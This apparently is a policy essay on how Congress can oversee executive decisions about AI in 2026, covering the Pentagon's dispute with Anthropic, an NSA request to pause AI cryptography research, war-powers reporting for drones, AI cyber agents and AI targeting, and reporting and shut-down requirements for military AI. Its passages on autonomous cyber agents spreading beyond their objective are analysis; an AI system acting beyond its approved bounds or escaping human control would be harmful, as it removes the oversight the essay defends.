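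Anthropic did not get everything it wanted from Lin's ruling. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote on September 3 that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The Washington case was still pending when Lin ruled, so the Pentagon could still rely on a second law.

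Congress's formal role was small. One of the two procurement laws requires the Pentagon to notify committees of Congress when it makes such a designation. But the threat to use the Defense Production Act required no notice, because officials never used the act. If a company gives in to such a threat, officials never have to defend an order to Congress or a judge. Members could follow the dispute only because people familiar with the meeting talked to Bloomberg the same day.

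### The pause in cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, appears to have got what it wanted from AI companies without even a public threat. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), reports that during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. It says that they told the government and that talks continued in private from the summer. It also reports that Google disclosed progress and that the administration asked the companies to pause this work.

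*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post on December 7, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been holding off since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. On December 3, The New York Times had reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

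The companies have been less direct. In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings, and consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. They did not mention a pause, and they quoted with approval a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

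On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). By then, three news organizations had reported a request, citing people involved in it or familiar with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said on a podcast that how to conduct such research was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make." Some kind of request therefore seems likely, even if the agency would not call it one.

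The NSA may now want something firmer. Reuters reported that the agency was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can ask models to do, and a first look at any important finding. Reuters's sources could not say whether these would be formal requirements. In the 1990s the government tried to control the spread of encryption through export rules and largely failed, partly because researchers and companies fought the rules openly.

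VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks the government is handling the encryption problem sensibly. There is a good case for secrecy here, because announcing which research had stopped could show a hostile government where to look. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects that experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to keep such weaknesses secret.

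The congressional intelligence committees are the obvious outsiders to check such orders, because they regularly handle classified matters. In the spring, the NSA's leader, General Joshua Rudd, briefed the two senior members of the Senate committee, Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Nextgov/FCW (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, meanwhile told Defense One that the Commerce Department should have a role in AI policy alongside the spy agencies. Leading members therefore knew by May that the NSA was testing advanced models.

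No public record shows when the NSA told Congress about the cryptography request, or whether it did so before the press reports. The companies' joint statement describes their dealings with "the US government" without mentioning Congress. If Anthropic's pause began in October, it had lasted one to two months when the New York Times reported it.

It is unclear whether existing law required a briefing. Intelligence agencies must keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The committees could argue that asking an American company to stop research to protect a national secret is one of those activities. The agency could reply that it was only giving security advice to companies that had asked for it. As with "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, the executive branch decides first whether the requirement applies, and in this case it might do so without anyone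 outside knowing that the question had come up.

### Who can sue, and who would rather not

An importer that has paid a tariff or a developer that has lost government business can show a financial injury, unlike members of Congress who sue over a war. Anthropic got its first court order before a 60-day limit would have run out. Importers waited much longer but won a binding decision from the Supreme Court.

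But companies sue for their own reasons, and Anthropic was unusual in publicly fighting a customer. Other developers may hold back because they want defense contracts, export licenses and help with permits for data centers. A company might also welcome an order that slows its rivals more than itself, or agree with the order, as Altman seemed to about cryptography. Many companies will accept a small burden, such as the reports Biden required, rather than pay lawyers to fight it.

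An informal request is harder to challenge, even for a company that objects. The company may have no written order to show a judge, and suing could reveal the secret the government wanted to protect. The Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But the company would have to prove that officials threatened it rather than merely asked.

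When a company complies instead of suing, the people affected by its decision have little chance of challenging the government in court themselves. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users and two states lacked standing to challenge federal pressure on platforms to remove posts. They had not shown clearly enough that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused their injuries or would do so again. A researcher who lost access to an AI model after an undisclosed request from the NSA would face the same difficulty, and would first have to find out that the request existed.

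## Would reporting duties reach military use of AI?

A company that receives a compute directive can sue the government, but often nobody outside the government can sue over the armed forces' use of AI in their own operations. Congress therefore depends heavily on what officials must tell it. The War Powers Resolution already requires reports, but only when the president sends "United States Armed Forces" into hostilities or certain foreign deployments.

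The War Powers Resolution does not define "armed forces". Section 8 treats assigning "members" of the armed forces to accompany foreign troops as an introduction of forces, so a government lawyer could argue that the armed forces are people and that a drone is just their equipment. Presidents have not read the law so narrowly when filing reports. Bill Clinton reported his 1998 cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, and Donald Trump reported his 2017 cruise missile strike on Syria, although the missiles carried no people and were launched from ships at sea.

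Jensen's *Future War and the War Powers Resolution* predicted that both of the law's main triggers, "armed forces" and "hostilities", would prove "completely inadequate" for drones and cyber tools. How accurate this prediction was depends on the operation.

### Drones with no crew

Suppose the Navy launches fifty armed drones from a ship to destroy radar stations in a country the United States is not fighting. Software flies the drones and picks targets from an approved list. The drones enter foreign airspace equipped for combat, so a president who follows the practice for missile strikes would report to Congress within 48 hours. The 60-day limit might not apply, because it covers only hostilities, and administrations have increasingly treated danger to Americans as part of the definition of hostilities.

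Obama's lawyers made this argument, among others, for Libya, and Trump's administration relied on it much more heavily for the boat strikes. Roll Call (2025) quoted a senior official saying the law "has been understood to apply to placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way." T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had explained the administration's position to a few lawmakers, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. By then the strikes had killed more than 60 people, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*.

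This reading would let uncrewed forces fight past the 60-day limit and would make the law protect strong countries better than weak ones. Under the 1975 definition, hostilities are imminent when US forces are at serious risk. A country whose missiles can reach American bases creates that risk even if the US aircraft are uncrewed, but the crew of a small boat does not.

| Operation | If hostilities require danger to Americans | If they do not |
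|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed drones bomb a target that cannot hit back | No 60-day limit | Limit applies |
| Uncrewed drones bomb a country that can strike US bases | Limit probably applies | Limit applies |
| AI agents shut down a foreign power grid | Probably no limit | Unclear, because no forces went anywhere |
| AI selects targets for crewed bombers | Limit applies | Limit applies |

The case for counting danger to Americans is serious. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution after the Vietnam War had killed about 58,000 of them, and a president should need the consent of citizens' representatives largely because war sends those citizens to risk their lives. Even Harold Koh, a longtime critic of presidential war powers, accepted a version of this argument over the Libya intervention.

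Opponents such as Brian Finucane, quoted in Truthout, rely on the House drafters' broader explanation of "hostilities", which Just Security reads as setting a low threshold. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, adds that Congress's 2019 resolution on Yemen counted the in-flight refueling of other countries' aircraft as hostilities. An American tanker crew might do that work far from any enemy. Trump vetoed the resolution, so it is evidence of Congress's view but not binding law.

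The opponents have the better reading, because a bombing campaign can start a war whether or not the first wave puts an American at risk. But no court is enforcing the law, so a president can act on the other reading.

### A cyber operation run by AI agents

Suppose US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations, tells a group of AI agents to enter a foreign air-defense network and prepare to shut it down. The agents look for weaknesses, write the code they need and move from machine to machine. An officer in Maryland has approved the objective but not the individual steps.

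No soldier, ship or aircraft has moved. In 2011, the Defense Department argued that cyber operations alone might not introduce armed forces. That argument fits this case even better than the ones it was written for, because the agents do much of what human operators used to do. The government under attack may still see the operation as a hostile act, especially if the agents spread into a hospital or a civilian airport. A Lawfare review of a recent book on national security AI describes a similar danger, in which autonomous cyber operations lead to unintended hostile acts and then to armed conflict, "leaving Congress on its back foot."

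The War Powers Resolution would probably apply to an operation using AI agents only once American forces were in the fighting or clearly about to be. By then, members of Congress would be deciding whether to support troops under threat, which is a much harder vote than whether to deploy the agents.

### AI that chooses targets for pilots

A crewed bombing campaign plainly introduces armed forces into hostilities, so the president must report it. But section 4 does not require the report to say who or what chose the targets.

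The war with Iran shows how much this can leave out. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources to locate enemy positions. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

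Before strikes like these, staff match each target with a weapon, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the target list into orders for individual units. Defense One reports that Maven speeds up at least some of this work. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Charles Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools, which he did not name, could complete in seconds processes that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

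On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, many of them children. Defense One took the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. GZERO Media, more cautiously, reports that investigations blamed outdated intelligence and that people suspect AI even when there is no evidence anyone used it. The two accounts are compatible, since faster targeting leaves less time to notice outdated intelligence, but the public evidence does not show that this happened at Minab.

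A group of Democrats in Congress called for an investigation into whether Maven had played a part. They had to ask because the War Powers Resolution's reporting duty does not require a president to mention AI.

### The notices Congress already gets

Congress also oversees military AI outside the War Powers Resolution. It has used the annual defense acts to require notices related to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons.

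The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, contrary to a common belief that it bans them. The Defense Department's directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That judgment can be about how, when and where to use a weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. Weapons subject to senior review need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from a slightly different three before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need."

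Two older laws cover secret operations. One has required the secretary of defense since 2017 to give written notice of sensitive military cyber operations. The other, the covert-action statute, applies to operations abroad in which the government means to hide its role. It requires the president to sign a "finding" that the action is necessary and to inform the intelligence committees.

| What officials must report | To whom | When | Main exception or gap |
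|---|---|---|---|
| A change to Directive 3000.09 (fiscal 2024 act) | Defense committees | Within 30 days afterward | New policy in a different document |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (fiscal 2025 act) | Defense committees | Once a year through 2029 | Probably software that only recommends targets |
| A waiver under the directive (fiscal 2026 act) | Defense committees | Within 30 days afterward | Systems outside the directive |
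| A sensitive military cyber operation | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterward | Covert actions and some wartime operations |
| A covert action | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances | Normally before it begins | Traditional military activities |

The "defense committees" are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a waiver notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the system and the waiver's duration. The fiscal 2026 act also added legal reviews to the topics covered in the annual report.

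The directive does not cover cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should update its definition to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Currently, Maven could speed up hundreds of strikes a day in Iran and probably never appear in a notice based on the directive.

Cyber agents are better covered. The 48-hour duty applies when an operation carries a medium or high risk of, for example, collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection. The target must also be a country or terrorist group with which US forces are not in hostilities, or with which the government has not publicly acknowledged hostilities. The statute borrows the word "hostilities" from the War Powers Resolution, so a president who says there are no hostilities to avoid the 60-day limit makes more cyber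 operations reportable. Trump wrote in his letter of May 1 that hostilities with Iran had ended, so by his account any risky cyber operation against Iran over the following weeks would have required a notice.

### What is known of compliance

Outsiders can check very little of this, because the notices go to committees and much of the subject is classified. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that, as of December 2023, the Pentagon had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the directive's review. A year later, officials were still "tight-lipped", according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). Committee members may know much more, but they cannot easily use it in public.

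A Pentagon memo on AI tested the duty to report changes to the directive in January 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that the memo had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The Congressional Research Service still listed that requirement as part of the directive in March, so the memo may have changed priorities without changing the rule. But if commanders treated the memo as overriding the directive, officials could argue that they had never modified the directive and owed Congress no notice. The reporting duty covers only changes to the directive, and a secretary of defense can issue instructions in many other documents.

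On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an updated directive within 90 days, or by September 3. A notice to Congress would have been due 30 days after the update. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have missed the deadline or finished a text it has not released.

The memorandum orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to report certain exceptions to two White House advisers within 30 days. Its published text does not mention Congress.

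Good notices also require staff who know what the systems do. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative arm, found that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts as of February 2026, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). With so few staff, the department might fail to report a problem because nobody noticed it, not because anyone hid it.

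Congress has also had trouble getting to see the rules that govern cyber operations. In 2018 Trump signed a classified memorandum that made offensive cyber operations easier to approve. Members of both parties asked to read it and got access in 2020, after Congress demanded it in a defense act. It is hard for members to judge a notice of a single operation unless they know what officials may now do on their own authority.

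### Deeks and the double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, names this problem in the title of her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. The inner box is the AI system, whose workings even its users may be unable to explain. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps the public and most of Congress from seeing how officials use the system.

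Deeks worries about bad policy as well as illegal conduct. In the Miller Center extract *Losing public law values*, she writes that secrecy can make policy worse because fewer people help to develop it and officials can hide their mistakes afterward. Her example is the incident that led to the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. She thinks more officials and members of Congress should have known the truth about that incident.

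*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposes the covert-action statute as a model for regulating high-risk uses of AI. Deeks's book develops the idea into a framework law. According to the Lawfare review, the law would restrict the use of high-risk systems, require reports like those for covert action and risky cyber operations, and add a notice like the one in the War Powers Resolution for certain AI decisions. In Just Security, Deeks writes that the country will have to rely on its usual "surrogates", especially the congressional committees that oversee the military and the intelligence agencies.

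The covert-action model suits AI better than the War Powers Resolution does. Congress would normally hear about an operation before it starts, and the duty to report would not depend on whether a soldier had crossed a border. A signed finding also makes it hard for a president to blame subordinates later. But the covert-action rules grew out of repeated failures, some of which would be easy to repeat with AI.

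### How officials got around covert-action reporting

In March 1984 CIA director William Casey told the Senate Intelligence Committee, in one sentence of a long briefing, that mines had been laid in Nicaragua's harbors. Its chairman, Barry Goldwater, did not understand the CIA's role until the following month, and was furious. That October, Congress barred the intelligence agencies from spending money to support the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

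Members of President Reagan's staff secretly kept the contras supplied anyway. In 1985 the administration also began arranging secret missile sales to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. The CIA helped with a shipment that November before Reagan had signed a finding. The agency's deputy director insisted on one, and in December Reagan signed a finding that purported to approve the shipment retroactively. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the signed finding.

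Reagan signed another finding in January 1986 and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Investigators then found that White House staff had diverted some of the profits to the contras. The law required the president to inform Congress of such operations "in a timely fashion", and the Justice Department argued that this left the timing almost entirely to him.

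Congress tightened the law in 1991. Findings must now be in writing, cannot approve an action retroactively and must cover any agency taking part, so a president cannot avoid the duty by using White House staff. But Congress kept the words "timely fashion" for cases where the president gives no advance notice. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to report within a few days in such cases, though he claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

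The findings requirement still had some effect in Iran-Contra, as the affair became known. It led a senior CIA official to object, and the officials who wanted to avoid Congress had to break the law or stretch it badly. In the harbor mining case, notice even led to a consequence once senators understood it. Both episodes suggest that a reporting duty is weakest when officials control the wording and timing of the notice, as they would with AI too. They could, for example, report a major new military use of AI only as "updated decision support for maritime operations."

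Limiting notice to eight leaders makes a technical subject even harder for Congress to evaluate. In 2003 the administration told a few members of Congress about a secret National Security Agency surveillance program. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff. A leader who is told that an AI model passed its safety tests has the same problem, unless someone who understands testing can ask what the tests were. An AI version of the covert-action law would need to let cleared technical staff into the briefing.

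Another weakness is that the reporting duty depends on which agency runs the operation. The covert-action statute exempts traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress put clandestine military cyber operations in that category. If the CIA sent an AI agent into a foreign network and meant to deny it, the president would have to sign a finding. If Cyber Command did the same, the law would require, at most, a notice within 48 hours afterward. Deeks's framework would work better if the duty depended on what the AI system was allowed to do, whichever agency ran it.

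### Report the decision to deploy

No legislature could oversee everything an AI system does in combat. Dickinson notes that the Phalanx gun, which warships already carry, automatically detects and destroys missiles that breach a ship's defenses. An engagement can be over in seconds. Reporting each target separately in the first 38 days of the Iran war would have required more than 13,000 notices, and an aide who spent ten minutes on each would have needed about 54 working weeks to read them.

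Officials make far fewer decisions to deploy a system, and they make them more slowly. The directive already requires senior approval before the military fields many autonomous weapons. Congress could require a copy of the approval document before fielding starts, when test results exist and members can still ask for changes. If they relied on the annual report, the committees might not hear about a weapon until almost a year after its first use.

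Later changes to how a weapon is used matter as much as its first approval. A drone that first attacks radar stations, with an officer approving each strike, becomes a very different weapon if commanders let it attack vehicles without approval. A useful reporting duty would therefore cover any decision to add a class of targets, extend the area of operation or stop requiring human approval. For a cyber operation run by AI agents, officials could report the objective, the networks that are off limits and who can stop the agents.

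A notice of that kind describes what officials expect the system to do, so the committees would need records they can sample afterward to find out what it did. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar requirement in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to keep records of target-selection data and logic and let operators intervene or shut them down. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

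The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. It would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

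Congress does not see the Pentagon's internal records unless someone is required to hand them over. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a proposal to send Congress incident reports and details of tests. None of these provisions was certain to make it into the final defense bill. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging negotiators to include strong rules.

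Congress has another opportunity in the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30. The command would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters, and the Pentagon wants it operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that creating a unified combatant command requires a statute. The Senate would also have to confirm a four-star commander. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, as Democrats take over the Senate.

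Members could use the law that creates the command to require advance notice of new deployments, and senators could ask the nominee to promise such notice. But their bargaining power is limited. In the memo that set these dates, the officials planning the command wrote that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

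## Is speed the real obstacle?

"Speed" can mean how quickly officials decide, how quickly the technology changes, or how quickly a decision becomes irreversible, and each creates a different problem for Congress. An official can take an afternoon to write an order pausing a training run, then lift it months later. A government could spend half a year deciding whether to let a company publish a model, but once others have downloaded it, nobody can take it back. Cases like the drone command therefore don't by themselves show that legislatures are too slow to check the executive on AI.

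### The timetable Congress gave itself

Section 7 of the War Powers Resolution gives each chamber 18 days to act on a concurrent resolution, 15 in committee and three on the floor, for a total of 36. If the chambers pass different texts, a conference committee with members from both has six days to agree on one, and each chamber must vote on the result within another six, which brings the total to about 48 days. The process could take longer because the chambers only have to appoint the committee's members "promptly".

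Section 6 has a separate timetable for authorizing a war. Members must introduce the measure by day 30, the first chamber must vote by day 39, and the second must vote by day 49. That leaves 11 days to settle any differences before the 60-day limit. According to a guide to these procedures written for the U.S. Congress, neither chamber has ever fully used this timetable. Both have usually authorized wars faster than it requires, under terms they agreed on each time.

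The Senate vote on June 23 completed Congress's resolution against the Iran war, 115 days after the first strikes on February 28. That is more than twice the 48 days, but slow procedure explains little of the difference. For most of the spring, opponents of the war could get votes but lacked a majority. They lost votes in the war's first week, and on April 16, day 47, they lost in the House by a single vote. Without the later two-week postponement in the House and the Senate's two extra days, the two chambers might still have taken until around day 99.

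### What changes while Congress deliberates

AI companies keep improving their models while legislators debate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this progress using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

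A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) over *d* days. The last column of the table instead uses a doubling time of 6.5 months, the midpoint of the six-to-seven-month long-run range that METR (2026) gave in a January note on the measure's limits.

| Period | Days | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 6.5 months |
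|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution, no conference | 36 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Concurrent resolution with a conference | 48 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| The 60-day limit | 60 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| First Iran strikes to the June vote | 115 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimated time horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. With an error of that size, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.9 to 2.2 over 115 days. But a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

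Even an accurate growth rate is only a rough guide to what Congress loses by waiting. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. It also cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over.

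More importantly, METR's measure describes what models can do, not how much harm a government decision causes. If an officer no longer has to approve each drone strike, the danger to people on the ground does not double because a model elsewhere has become better at programming. Growth in capability matters more when legislators are judging the models themselves. A committee that is briefed in March on the best model and votes in late June may be relying on a description of a system that is, by METR's measure, about half as capable as the newest one. Legislators can ask for a new briefing before they vote. Debating faster would not solve the problem, since even 36 days allows noticeable change.

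### The case for executive speed

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for a fast executive in Federalist No. 70, a 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution. He wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more easily to one person than to a large group (text from the National Constitution Center). He thought a large legislature was better suited to deliberating and winning the public's confidence. His argument supports letting the president act first in an emergency, but it is also a reason for Congress to examine the decision afterward.

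Posner and Vermeule expect Congress to hand over power in a crisis, but they doubt that it can do even that well. In the law review article *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, they adopt the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. Before a crisis, legislators do not know what rules they will need, and no group of them gains much by pushing for rules that might never matter. Once the crisis has begun, they depend on experts who disagree and may be unable to share what they know, while the public wants action.

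This describes a plausible AI emergency fairly well. Suppose officials learn that a foreign government is copying an unreleased model from a company's data center. Someone would have to order the company to cut the connection within minutes, and no legislature could vote on that order in time.

Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, replies that urgency is a reason to follow rules rather than abandon them. When his daughter lay in a coma and needed a transfusion, one nurse read the blood type from the bag and another from her chart, then they swapped and read both again. They did this even though seconds mattered, because people under pressure make fatal mistakes, and the hospital had worked out the procedure when nobody was in a hurry. A legislature could likewise debate in advance who may order a data center offline, what evidence that person needs and who must confirm it.

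Hospitals see the same emergencies again and again, while a national security crisis may be new. Holmes responds that people under stress fail in familiar ways even when the threat is new. They freeze, or fixate on one danger and miss another, and they are slow to admit mistakes. This is persuasive, but hospital procedures also improve with use, and governments have had few AI emergencies to learn from, so the first rules would probably need revision.

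Posner and Vermeule's point about motivation is harder to answer. The chip export bill is a rule made in advance, and it had overwhelming committee support in January 2026. Its supporters still needed most of the year, and perhaps a scandal, to get it into the defense bill.

However, their argument applies only to decisions that are actually urgent, and officials take months over many decisions about AI. About three months passed between the license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip and the decision to grant licenses. About eleven months passed between President Biden's reporting order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule. Six months after President Trump ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had apparently not published one. Congress could have held hearings and finished a 48-day procedure during any of these periods.

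In such cases Congress is late mainly because officials deliberate in private. If they spend ten weeks weighing a decision and announce it on the day it takes effect, the decision looks sudden to legislators. Congress would gain much of that time if officials had to tell the relevant committees when they began seriously considering a change, although officials would be reluctant to reveal advice they had not yet accepted.

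### When Congress has moved fast

On September 14, 2001, three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the authorization to use force against those responsible. Only one member, Representative Barbara Lee of California, voted against it. Both chambers took it up by unanimous consent, which let them skip the committee stages and waiting periods in the War Powers Resolution. Bush signed it on September 18. The Patriot Act, a much longer law on surveillance and policing, took effect on October 26, 45 days after the attacks.

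Congress was nearly as fast in the financial crisis of 2008. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* recounts how the Federal Reserve used its existing powers to deal with the most immediate danger, lending the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for a 79.9 percent stake. The Treasury then asked Congress for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with few limits on how it spent the money. The House rejected the plan on September 29, and stock prices plunged. Congress enacted a revised version two weeks after the Treasury's proposal.

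These laws show that Congress can act within days or weeks when majorities agree. They are weaker evidence that Congress can restrain a president as quickly, because each gave the executive new powers it had asked for. In January 2026, the Senate advanced a measure against further force in Venezuela within days of the raid there, but the measure failed the following week after two senators changed their minds.

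Congress probably scrutinized the 2001 authorization less because it acted quickly. It set no end date and named no countries, and President Obama was still relying on the law to fight the Islamic State 13 years later. In 2004 the Supreme Court read the law as allowing the government to detain enemy combatants, a power not mentioned in the text. But Posner and Vermeule find that Congress cut back the administration's original proposals for both the authorization and the Patriot Act, though the final laws still gave the administration large new powers.

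Rejecting the 2008 bailout gave members of Congress a little more time, which they used to add oversight. They also gave the Treasury more power than it had requested and added many unrelated tax breaks to win votes. Posner and Vermeule call the oversight provisions "of uncertain force and scope".

More time does not guarantee better scrutiny. The House allowed 17 hours of general debate on the 2002 authorization to invade Iraq, and Congress still gave Bush broad authority for a war that many of its supporters later regretted. Much of the intelligence that members relied on when they voted for the authorization was wrong. For a vote on AI, a week with independent technical advice might be more useful than two months with only the administration's account.

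### What officials can still undo

A late vote can still matter if officials can reverse the decision. The table compares several AI decisions on this point.

| Decision | What officials can still undo | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| License a chip export | Revoke the license for chips not yet shipped | Chips already delivered |
| Order a pause in training | Lift the order | The company's lost time |
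| Allow a company to publish a model's weights | Forbid later releases | Copies others have downloaded |
| Let software strike without human approval | Require approval again | Deaths and damage already caused |
| Ask a company to stop a line of research | Withdraw the request | Discoveries made later than they could have been |

For chip exports, how much Congress can stop depends on the shipping schedule. Suppose a company has a license for 50,000 H200 chips and ships 500 a day. If Congress stopped the sale on day 36, it would block 32,000 chips. On day 48 it would block 26,000, and after day 100 none would be left. A seller who expected a vote would ship faster, so the real number could be much lower. A waiting period before the first shipment, like the 30 days in the House chip bill, gives Congress a fixed period to act before any chips ship.

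Congress would have almost no time to act once a model's weights were published. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a one-gigabit internet connection could copy in a little over two hours. After that, the government could order the publisher to remove the file, but it could not reach every copy in the United States, let alone those in other countries.

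A pause order is at the other extreme, because Congress could review it at any time and still give the company most of what it wanted. At METR's rate, though, a company that paused for 115 days would restart about one doubling behind rivals that had kept going. If officials had ordered the pause because the model was dangerous, lifting it too early could do more lasting harm than keeping it for another month.

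Officials may also leave a reversible decision in place for years, as presidents have done with the 1979 emergency over Iran. Congress can review a continuing order effectively only if members know about it and their vote has some legal or political effect. Officials could easily withdraw the private request to pause cryptography research, but members cannot ask them to do so if they have not heard of it.

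Later review is therefore most useful when a decision has continuing effects, as with a training pause, a long series of shipments or permission for software to choose targets. The sooner Congress acts, the more of those effects it can prevent. When the main effect is immediate and permanent, a later vote can only affect future decisions. If Congress voted 48 days after officials let a company publish a model's weights, it could stop the company from publishing its next model, but anyone who had downloaded the first could keep using it.

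## Which legal designs have held better than notice and disapproval?

A continuing order gives Congress time to act, but the president can still veto a resolution to end it. Some laws avoid this by ending the order unless Congress approves it. Others give officials less room to interpret the trigger, let somebody check their reports, or let an outsider enforce the rules. Congress has tried few of these designs on AI, so most of the evidence comes from tariffs, policing, surveillance and foreign parliaments.

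### Triggers that leave less to interpret

Government lawyers have spent fifty years narrowing the word "hostilities", and a definition in the statute would make that harder. The *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act*, a 2023 House bill introduced by Democrat Jim McGovern with Republican Nancy Mace, defines hostilities as any "continuous or intermittent" use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against US forces, including force they use remotely or through cyber operations. The word "intermittent" undercuts the theory of separate incidents, and including remote force counters the arguments about Libya and the drug boats. The bill also defines "substantially enlarge" as adding 1,000 troops or 25 percent, whichever is less, within 30 days.

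The definition would still miss some uses of AI. Disabling a radar network may not count as potentially lethal force. The bill also defines US forces as "individuals", so a lawyer could argue that the term excludes software acting alone.

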